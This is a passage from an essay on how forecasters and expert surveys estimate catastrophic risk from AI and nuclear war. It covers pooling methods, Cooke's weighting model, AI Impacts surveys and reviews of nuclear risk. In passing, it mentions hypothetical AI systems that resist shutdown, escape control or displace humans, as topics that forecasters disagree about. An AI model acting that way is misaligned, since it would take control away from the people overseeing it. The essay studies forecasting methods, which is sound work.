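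The groups also expected different things by 2030, but resolving those questions would leave most of the gap between their risk forecasts. For example, the concerned group's median probability of finding evidence of misalignment was 40%, and the sceptics' was 1%. The best single crux closed about 5% of the gap. Several surprises at once might close more, but the organisers did not ask how people would react to them. There is also a limit to how much sceptics can expect their forecasts to rise. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because that alone would bring their current forecast above 0.1%. The two sides may also imagine different events when they answer the same question. If an AI "resists shutdown", a concerned participant may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a laboratory result that only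 technically counts.

Expectations about the longer term explain more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group saw a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics 30%.

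The medians are close partly because these outcomes include a halving of the population and very low human well-being as well as extinction, and partly because the period is longer. The survey doesn't show how much each contributes. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, it would imply a risk of about 2.7% by 2100, more than 20 times their closing forecast for existential catastrophe. People are also likely to have less firm opinions about the year 3000 than about 2100, so similar medians are weaker evidence of agreement.

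The last explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. This would explain how people could understand an argument and accept its claims without being moved by it, since they would give that kind of reasoning little weight.

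It is the hardest of the four to test with this study, which covered only AI. One reader of the summary said nobody knows whether the concerned group trusts long arguments in general or only on this subject. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, whatever their temperament, because the historical record favours the other side. A third agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned group, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to convince people with good forecasting records. That is a fair reason for doubt, although those records cover only short-range questions. The institute would like to test the explanation directly by checking whether the same split appears in other debates.

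Adversarial collaborations rarely end with one side adopting the other's view, even when the two sides can run experiments together. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds. The forecasters working on AI had no experiment to run, so it is less surprising that they came to understand the dispute better but kept roughly the same forecasts.

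### Help from AI

The 2023 project needed moderators for dozens of calls and staff to turn hundreds of ideas into questions, and AI could do some of that work. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI to assist scientists on opposing sides of a dispute in psychology. Opponents in such a project jointly design a decisive test, which they can usually run soon afterwards. No such test exists for extinction by 2100, so the closest equivalent is for AI to suggest cruxes.

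Dai and colleagues tested how well language models do this. They gave eight models recent news articles and 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question, they asked for one crux that would resolve within a particular 30-day period, then measured how far the market's probability moved around the time the crux resolved. More capable models did better, but even the best only narrowly beat a baseline that chose moments at random, scoring 0.016 bits against 0.007. For comparison, the crux in the example above is worth 0.011 bits to A. This method can't score cruxes about extinction by 2100, because it needs an active market whose prices respond to news.

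Models are also poor at predicting where their own forecasts will differ. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to name the cruxes of a forecast before making it. They then had the models forecast the same event many times and compared pairs of forecasts to find the factual questions on which they disagreed. For one basketball game, a model named free-throw performance, but its forecasts differed on whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Across 59 games and 15 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, the cruxes named in advance had little relation to the real ones. Missing information cannot explain the result for the games, because the models had the same scouting reports when they named the cruxes as when they made the forecasts.

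Human forecasters may have the same weakness, and the institute's search for cruxes depended heavily on what people thought would change their minds. Researchers could easily adapt Reber and colleagues' procedure by pairing each sceptic's rationale with each concerned participant's (121 pairs for two groups of 11) and having a model list the factual questions on which the two disagree. The participants would then give conditional forecasts on the most common questions. If those questions had a higher VOD than the METR question, asking about the wrong things would be part of the reason the 2023 project closed so little of the gap.

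## Deciding how much weight each expert gets

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's final median forecast was 20% and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. A government or funder that wants one number has to combine forecasts like these, either by treating all the forecasters alike or by giving some more weight. The formula used to combine them can change the result by a factor of nine, and the choice of forecasters may matter just as much.

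### Three ways to pool

Suppose five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%. The table shows three ways to pool their answers, and what happens if one of the extreme answers changes.

| Method | Original answers | 40% becomes 80% | 0.1% becomes 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.3% | 17.3% | 9.3% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

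Researchers calculate the geometric mean of odds by converting each of the five probabilities to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the fifth root and converting the result back to a probability.

The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks one of the five experts has the correct probability but has no idea which. The most worried expert then contributes 8 of the mean's 9.3 percentage points. Giving an outlier this much influence is reasonable because a one-in-five chance that the risk is really 40% is a good reason to worry.

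The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, so making an extreme answer more extreme doesn't change it. Someone who uses the median assumes that the size of an extreme answer carries no information. This is sensible if extreme answers mostly come from typing errors, misread questions or people who don't think in probabilities, but not if the person who answered 40% knows something the others don't.

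The geometric mean of odds makes sense for someone who treats the five answers as noisy readings of the same evidence, with errors that are as likely to double the odds as to halve them. It gives the 40% answer much less influence than the arithmetic mean does, but it is very sensitive to tiny answers, and a single answer of zero makes the whole result zero.

Pooling odds also handles new evidence consistently. If all five experts see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, their odds double and so do the pooled odds. With the mean probability, the result depends on whether the update comes before or after averaging. Averaging the five updated probabilities gives 14%, but applying the same ratio to the original mean of 9.3% gives 17%.

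None of the three methods can produce an answer outside the experts' range, even when the combined evidence justifies one. Suppose two experts both start at 1%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each reports 2.9%, so all three methods give 2.9%. Someone who started at 1% and had both pieces of evidence would report 8.3%. Pooling therefore works best after the experts have shared what they know, which is one reason to hold the discussion first.

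There is good evidence for pooling in general. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 2022 tournament's first resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts. That comparison doesn't show whether the median beats the other two methods, and it provides little evidence about probabilities as small as these. For catastrophic risks, it seems best to publish both the mean and the median, because readers can tell from a large gap between them that a few very worried people account for most of the mean.

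### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed the classical model, the best-known way to weight experts by their results. Experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions from their field, to which only the researchers know the answers. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding.

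These values divide the possible answers into four bins, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about 1 true answer in the first bin, 9 in each of the middle two and 1 in the last. Cooke measures how far the actual shares (s) are from the expected shares (p):

distance = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To find it, researchers multiply the distance by twice the number of questions and look the result up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

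Suppose the true answers to 20 questions fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 across a cautious expert's four bins, and 4, 6, 6 and 4 across a confident expert's. The cautious expert scores 0.62 and the confident one 0.006, because the confident expert's ranges missed the truth on 8 questions when they should have missed about 2.

An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be of any use, so Cooke adds an information score. It has the same form as the distance, but compares the probability in each bin with the share of the plausible range that the bin takes up. If the plausible answers run evenly from 0 to 100, an expert who says 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15 on that question, while one who says 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23. The weight combines the two scores:

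weight = calibration score × average information score

If the confident expert's average information score is 1.15 and the cautious expert's is 0.23, their weights are 0.007 and 0.14. The cautious expert gets about 95% of the total weight, even though the confident expert's ranges are much narrower. Calibration scores often differ by factors of a hundred or more, and information scores by much less, so calibration usually determines the weights. Researchers also set a calibration cutoff, below which an expert gets no weight. They choose the cutoff that gives the pooled forecast the best score on the test questions.

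The usual alternative is to weight experts equally. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke compared equal weights with performance weights on 33 professional studies done since 2006. Performance weights did better in 32 of them, but this test favored them because it used the same questions that had set the weights. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the pooled forecasts on the rest. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, they would do better in that many or more by chance about once in a thousand times.

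However, the score in that comparison multiplies calibration by information. On the held-out questions, equal weights were better calibrated, but performance weights won because their pooled ranges contained about twice as much information. A reactor designer who needs a usable failure rate may accept that trade, while a government estimating how bad a pandemic could get may prefer the wider range that equal weights give.

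Deniz Marti, Thomas Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021) tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They took real panels and repeatedly shuffled the answers to each question at random among the panel's members. If luck alone separated the good experts from the bad ones, members of the shuffled panels should have differed as much in performance as members of the real ones, but the real members differed more. So some people are consistently better than others at judging quantities in their own field, at least across a single set of questions. Cooke helped to write both studies, so a replication by people with no stake in the method would be reassuring.

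### Test questions for events without precedent

A good test question requires the same kind of judgement as the question that matters. An engineer who estimates how often a new valve will fail can be tested on valves already in service. For extinction from AI, the closest test questions are about benchmark scores, training costs and counts of past incidents. These test how well someone follows AI progress, but not how well they can judge how governments would respond to an AI system that had escaped control, or whether the system would win.

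Readers of Hadshar's summary of the tournament disagreed about which knowledge matters more for forecasting AI risk. One argued that expertise counts for more in AI than in geopolitics, because most people grow up with a passable understanding of geopolitics and can look up how often similar events have happened, while AI is technical and has few precedents. Another replied that extinction from AI would involve a struggle between humans and machines, so forecasting it is partly a geopolitical question, on which superforecasters know more than software researchers. Someone who agrees with the first reader would test forecasters on AI, while someone who agrees with the second would test them on wars and treaties, and the two tests could easily produce opposite weights.

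Small probabilities also make calibration hard to test. Suppose researchers want to know whether people who say 3% or people who say 0.38% are better calibrated, so they collect other kinds of possible disasters to which the two groups give those same probabilities. With 20 independent cases, there is a 54% chance that no disaster happens even if 3% is right. It takes about 100 cases to reduce that chance to 5%, and with that many cases the chance would be 68% if 0.38% were right. Few elicitations ask experts that many test questions of any kind.

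### What the 2025 accuracy check implies for weights

The tournament's first 38 resolved questions are the closest thing to test questions for these forecasters, though the organisers didn't design them for that purpose. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. Weights based on overall accuracy would therefore be nearly equal. All the groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters, on average, didn't beat a formula that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change.

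The overall tie hides opposite errors. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the AI results that actually occurred.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU benchmark (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY benchmark (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal standard at the mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

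Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. AI and climate experts both expected more from technology than superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

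Weighting people by the AI questions alone gives the AI experts too much weight if the four results are treated as independent. Multiplying the probabilities in each column and dividing one product by the other gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts. Starting from equal weights, Bayes' rule would then give them 98% of the weight, for a pooled extinction risk of 2.96%. But the four results mostly reflect one fact, that language models improved faster than expected. Counting them as a single piece of evidence of average strength reduces the ratio to about 2.8 and the pooled risk to 2.3%. Choosing the AI questions after seeing the results also makes it more likely that the pattern won't last.

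Timing also biases the comparison, as a reader of Hadshar's summary noticed. Forecasts of slow progress fail as soon as a milestone is passed, while forecasts of fast progress can only fail at the deadline. One question in the next batch, due in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a probability of 9% and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.1.

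If the superforecasters accepted that they had been wrong about the speed of AI, their median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 would probably rise, but not by much. In Hadshar's summary, it more than quadruples if powerful AI arrives by 2070, but only to about 1%, a third of the experts' 3%. This fits the finding that accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, since someone can be badly wrong about benchmarks and still have a defensible opinion about whether humanity would survive.

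New events don't always help to decide which forecasters to trust, because forecasters interpret them differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how forecasters responded when the AI company Anthropic chose to withhold its Mythos model. Those who expected governments to impose restrictions early took the decision as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. Those who expected later restrictions argued that voluntary restraint by companies makes government action less necessary. The same decision could therefore make both groups more confident in their forecasts.

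### Scoring people on other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring is meant for questions where forecasts cannot be scored against the outcome. Researchers divide skilled forecasters into groups that cannot communicate, and reward each person for predicting another group's median answer. If a forecaster believes the other group is competent and trying to find the truth, their best strategy is to estimate the true probability and submit that. This gives forecasters a reason to think hard about the year 2100 and lets researchers score them without waiting until then.

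Scoring experts on how well they predict another group's forecast fails when they know something that the other group doesn't. Suppose an AI researcher has seen worrying test results that are not yet public and thinks the risk is 10%, but expects the other group to say 1%. Her best strategy is to write 1%. That answer would accurately reflect what the other group believes but leave out the information that a decision-maker needs. Survey organizers can reduce this problem by also asking experts for their own forecasts.

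In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts also gave lower estimates of risk. Giving them more weight would therefore lower the pooled estimates of the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100. The experts' estimate would fall from 6% to 1.1% and the superforecasters' from 1% to 0.4%, narrowing the gap between the groups from sixfold to less than threefold.

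One objection is that superforecasters were mainly predicting one another. They made up 88 of the 117 people whose forecasts produced the two medians for extinction from AI, so anyone who assumed that others agreed with them would have scored well if their own forecast was low and badly if it was high. Researchers could remove most of this effect by scoring members of each group only on their predictions of the other group.

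The objection doesn't explain everything, though. According to a reader of Hadshar's summary, the top fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. If they had expected everyone to agree with them, they would have been wrong by a factor of four. So they probably understood other people's views to some extent, although they were only about 18 of the 88 superforecasters.

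It isn't clear that this makes them better judges of the risk. Hadshar notes evidence that people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also more accurate on short-range questions. If that accuracy carried over to long-range questions, and accurate people were less worried, participants with better scores on the 38 resolved questions should have given lower risk estimates, but they didn't. This is a reason not to use reciprocal scores as weights yet, though it isn't conclusive, because 38 questions is a small sample and several measured much the same thing.

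Researchers can also mistake predictions of other people's answers for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same experts about AI. In one survey, it asked them what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

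The share of panelists a forecaster expects to call progress rapid can be very different from the probability the forecaster gives the rapid scenario. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of panelists to call it rapid, will answer 23% despite seeing almost no chance of the rapid scenario. A forecaster who thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist calls it rapid will also answer 23%.

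### Who gets counted

Every method so far starts from a list of people, so its result can depend on who was recruited. Some 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Suppose, for illustration, that experts who had attended one put the risk at 6% on average and the others put it at 1%. The average across all the experts would be 3.1%. If only 9% of them had attended, as among the superforecasters, the average would be 1.5%, about half as high, solely because different experts were recruited.

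Whether to give less weight to experts who attended the meetups depends on how they formed their opinions. If they absorbed them from friends there, many of them are repeating one opinion, and giving each expert full weight counts it several times. If they studied AI risk, found it alarming and then looked for others who agreed, reducing their weight would penalise them for their conclusion. Both have probably happened. A survey that asked people when they first became worried and when they first attended would help distinguish the two cases.

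Definitions of expertise cause similar problems. Saeri and colleagues accepted people into their Delphi study if they had worked on AI risk for at least two years or produced at least three substantive works on it. Nearly 99% qualified through their work experience. These requirements are sensible, but people who think the risks are negligible rarely spend two years working on them. Of the experts who gave their region, 79% were in North America or Europe and two were in Africa. Only nine experts, or 4%, worked at a frontier AI company, where people see the most capable systems first.

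Interviews with company insiders have the opposite problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, describes a video series in which the non-profit Palisade Research interviews 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and acknowledges that safety team members are overrepresented. The interviews show why these people are worried, but they can't show how common the worry is inside the companies.

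### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has tried to avoid choosing experts by hand. Since 2023, it has invited every author it can reach who published at six leading outlets for AI research in a given year to take its survey. It has run the survey four times, most recently in December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. The survey defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

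| Survey year | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of human extinction or similar | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

The figures for the latest survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The risk question in the first survey was about "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Later surveys added a question about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

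The median risk doubled between the last two surveys, but opinion may have changed only a little. People like round numbers, so the median tends to be either 5% or 10% and to move straight from one to the other. In the latest survey, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If slightly fewer had done so, the median would have been below 10%, perhaps still 5%. The share who gave at least 25%, which was 26%, is more informative because it doesn't depend on which side of a round number the middle respondent falls.

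The dates forecast for machine intelligence have moved more steadily, coming 19 years closer since 2016. Different people answer each time, so part of the shift could reflect who replied. The dates also depend heavily on the question. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when every occupation would become fully automatable, the date for an even chance was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The two questions differ, but it is hard to think of a difference that would justify a gap of half a century.

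The wording of the risk question also affects the estimates people give. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned people to one of three versions. One asked about extinction or similar disempowerment caused by future AI advances, another added "within the next 100 years", and the third asked only about cases caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The third describes a narrower set of events than the first, so its probability should be no higher. Yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for each of the others. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

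### The critics and Grace's reply

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several AI researchers said the 2023 survey was slanted towards alarm. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without saying how extinction would happen, what the AI could do or when it would exist. He also thought such talk distracts from more urgent problems. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer, objecting that some told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist.

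Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey's list of outlets left out the main AI ethics conferences. She did not answer her own invitation because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work, and she suspected that the survey attracts junior people and those keen to be heard. Some critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism.

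Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers most of these points in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part, so worried researchers had no special reason to open it. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least concerned, the median would still have been 5%. She also says that funding for this work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please anyone.

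These are good answers to the charge that people left in disgust halfway through, but they are less helpful on the 85% who never took part. Grace has some evidence on that group, because AI Impacts looked up the details of many non-respondents in 2023. Women, who tend to expect less extreme outcomes in either direction, responded at about two-thirds of the average rate. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia also responded less often, and they gave higher risk estimates than others. The known biases therefore partly cancel out, but we can't infer much from people's sex and place of study about whether they share Dietterich's objections.

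Some survey results are more sensitive to a biased sample than others. In the 2024 survey, about 10% of those invited replied, and 51% of those who answered the risk questions gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. If 45% of nonrespondents would have said the same, the median for all the researchers would fall below 10%. That is a small difference, so the exact median is unreliable. But for the share of all researchers giving at least 10% to fall below a quarter, the share among nonrespondents would have to be under about 22%, less than half the rate among respondents. That would take a much stronger bias than Grace's checks suggest.

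Portfolio also mentions a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. It is probably the one Grace criticises for its 4% response rate. The results are compatible anyway, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something that is already happening. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83% thought that false information spread with AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals.

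Grace's most persuasive evidence that the survey did not over-represent worried people comes from respondents who had barely considered the subject. In 2023, those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. They are unlikely to have joined out of concern about extinction, but they also have the weakest claim to expertise about it. Relying on them to show that the sample is fair, as AI Impacts does, therefore weakens the case that the respondents know the answer.

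### Whether anyone is an expert on this

Dietterich's deeper objection is that most respondents don't carry out a careful risk analysis, and nobody asks them to justify their numbers. He would rather fund research on each risk. AI Impacts concedes much of this. Grace writes that researchers' forecasts differ so widely that they must be fairly inaccurate on average, and that people should treat the results as rough estimates. She also accepts that it's unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction.

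She defends the surveys on two grounds. First, they disprove the claim people used to make that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and guesses from thousands of fairly well-informed people are better than the unstated guess of whoever is making the decision. The first point is clearly right, and it doesn't require the respondents to be good forecasters. The second is weaker, because averaging guesses removes errors that differ from person to person but not errors that people share.

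Some critics suspect that people write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely", and point out that the public's medians fell sharply when the tournament's organisers changed the format of the question. Grace replies that someone who meant one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy way of writing a tiny number. This reply seems right for the upper half of the answers, but it is less convincing for people who have never had to decide between one in twenty and one in two thousand.

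If nobody is an expert on the whole question, researchers can look for people who know about its parts. The Forecasting Research Institute already does something like this when it recruits separately for its projects on particular risks. In the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a staff member explains that this lets it recruit people who know the risk model in detail. With a list of premises like Carlsmith's, AI researchers could get most of the weight on whether dangerous systems are hard to avoid building, and specialists in security and government could get most of the weight on whether people would regain control.

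Weighting experts separately on each premise can change the result far more than giving each expert a single overall weight. Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to 5.1% and the superforecasters' medians to 0.2%. Using Carlsmith's numbers for the first three premises, about how AI will develop, and the superforecasters' for the last three, about what happens after deployment, gives 0.1%. Doing the reverse gives 10.3%. Both results lie outside the range of the original two totals, where any weighted average of those totals would have to fall. The figures are only illustrative, since multiplying medians is unreliable and people may have pictured different systems when they judged the early premises. But they show why it helps to ask what each group is supposed to be expert in before deciding how much weight it deserves.

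For some decisions, the weights hardly matter. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. According to Hadshar, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold. The weights matter much more to a regulator who wants to keep the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, because one group's median is above 1% and the other's is below it.

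## How reviews of nuclear war risk use expert opinion

A decision-maker who has weighted experts against one another must still decide how much weight to give their opinions relative to other evidence. For nuclear war, that evidence includes the bombing of two cities in 1945, decades of crises and false alarms that ended without a launch, and models of how a war could start. The main reviews agree that this evidence is too limited to replace expert judgement, but they disagree about whether experts should supply a final probability, the inputs to a model, or no probabilities at all.

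### Methods compared across risks

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument.

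They rated ten methods on four criteria: rigour (how well a method uses the limited evidence), treatment of uncertainty, accessibility (whether a small research group could manage it) and utility (whether the results help with policy and communication). The table covers eight of the ten.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
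| Extrapolation from past events and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi or IDEA | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |

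Beard and colleagues don't pick a single best method, but they rate large models, Bayesian networks and structured expert elicitation highest. At the time of their review, researchers had adapted large models to climate change, pandemics and asteroids, but not to nuclear war. Bayesian networks, which represent how the parts of a system influence one another, need a probability for every link, and for nuclear war most of those would have to come from experts. Structured elicitation is therefore the strongest practical option for this risk, either alone or as a source of inputs to the other methods.

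They argue for the Delphi method because it draws on several disciplines, makes people justify their answers and lets them revise. Yet in 2020 they knew of no Delphi study that had quantified existential risk. They accept that organisers can pick a biased panel and that panellists may go along with the group. The ratings are informal judgements, so small differences between rows mean little.

Beard and colleagues complain that researchers keep citing weak estimates when better ones exist. Several authors cite a 2006 working paper for a probability of extinction, although its author never published it and no copy is available online. Existential risk researchers also often cite an estimate of how frequently supervolcanoes erupt that many volcanologists consider pessimistic. Beard and colleagues mostly blame concern for reputation, since researchers sound less credible when they admit to being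 unsure and give critics something to attack when they set out their reasoning.

In a 2020 reply, Seth Baum, a risk analyst who has built models of nuclear war, pointed out that methods that are easier to use tend to produce worse results, a pattern visible in the table. He also argued that decisions only sometimes require a probability, so analysts should begin with the decision.

In an earlier evaluation, published in 2013, Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel proposed that a panel of experts study the results of every other method before giving an overall probability. Beard and colleagues object that this would blend quite different perspectives into one and make studies more expensive. The first objection seems right only if the panel's number is the only result published.

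Tonn and Stiefel also described a way for one person to show how much a piece of evidence leaves undecided. In an example from Beard and colleagues, someone might decide that human adaptability gives 30% support to humanity surviving the next thousand years and 10% to it not surviving. The other 60% stays unassigned until more evidence comes in. With ordinary probabilities, the person would have to divide that 60% between the two outcomes.

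### Why the historical record is not enough

In *Elicited Expert Knowledge*, a chapter in a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory book on the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail, Booker explains why analysts of this risk rely on experts. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, people interpret the close calls differently, and no theory of how nations behave is good enough to make up for the limited data.

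In the 2022 tournament, the base rate of nuclear catastrophe depended on what forecasters counted. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they most often gave it as zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two in 77 years, or zero if they excluded the Second World War as exceptional. Some applied the rule of three, under which an event that has not happened in n years probably has an annual probability below 3/n. Over 77 years, that gives a ceiling of 3.9% a year, which is too high to rule out much.

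Counting the 1945 bombings as a single event gives a nuclear attack a 1.3% chance each year, or a 10% chance of another by 2030. The superforecasters' median forecast for a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by then was 4%, so they evidently thought the estimate from this simple count was too high.

Near misses add cases, but someone has to judge how close each one came to war. Booker lists two estimates of the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in war. President Kennedy put it between one in three and even, while McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later put it at up to one in 100. If such a crisis occurs once in 77 years, the chance of war over the next 20 years is about 8% using Kennedy's lower figure and at most 0.3% using Bundy's. The two men's judgments of the same crisis therefore lead to forecasts that differ by a factor of more than 30.

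The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study that Congress ordered, notes that governments may have fixed the fault behind a past false alarm or left others undiscovered. It also gives an example of a misleading count. One terrorism database lists 13 events involving radiological weapons, but ten of them were by one man, who posted radioactive minerals to Japanese government offices over three days.

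The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan have drawn opposite conclusions from the same history. Waltz argues that deterrence has worked and will go on working, while Sagan argues that it is prone to failure. Booker attributes this to wishful thinking on both sides, which may be unfair, because unbiased people could easily disagree about what the record shows. The chance of getting through 77 years without a nuclear war is 93% if the annual risk is 0.1% and 46% if it is 1%, so the record favours the lower figure by a factor of only two.

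### The safeguards Booker asks for

Booker's example of how not to ask experts is a survey that the office of US senator Richard Lugar published in 2005. Respondents estimated the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion" anywhere in the world over the following decade. The 79 answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The most common range was 1–9%, the median was between 20% and 30%, and the mean was about 31%. A cluster of respondents chose 50–59%, and Booker suspects that some answered 50% because they didn't know.

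The question didn't specify an attacker, a political situation or what counts as an attack. Two experts could therefore appear to agree because both gave a high probability, even if one thought a terrorist attack was likely and a war between states unlikely, and the other thought the reverse.

Booker's main safeguard is to break the problem into specific questions and put each to experts on that part. She prefers in-person interviews, ideally with two interviewers, one who knows the subject and one who knows elicitation. The interviewers ask experts to think aloud, define words such as "plausible" and state their assumptions. They then send the answers back for the experts to check. She wants the panel to include opposing camps, and she would show a decision-maker the full spread of answers instead of an average.

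Careful interviews cost much more than a questionnaire, and they cannot create knowledge that nobody has. Booker accepts this and tells interviewers to record what experts don't know rather than press them for an answer.

### How the definition changes the number

Later studies defined the event more precisely. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely a nuclear catastrophe was by 2045, the centenary of Hiroshima. The median forecast was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, according to the press release, *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (PR Newswire). The table compares these medians with the older results. For the 2022 tournament, "experts" means nuclear specialists.

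| Study | Event | Horizon | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, 2005 | An attack involving a nuclear explosion | Next ten years | 20–29% (79 people) | Not asked |
| 2022 tournament | One use of a nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people | By 2030 | 4.5% (4) | 4% (37) |
| Williams and colleagues | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | By 2045 | 5% (110) | 1% (41) |
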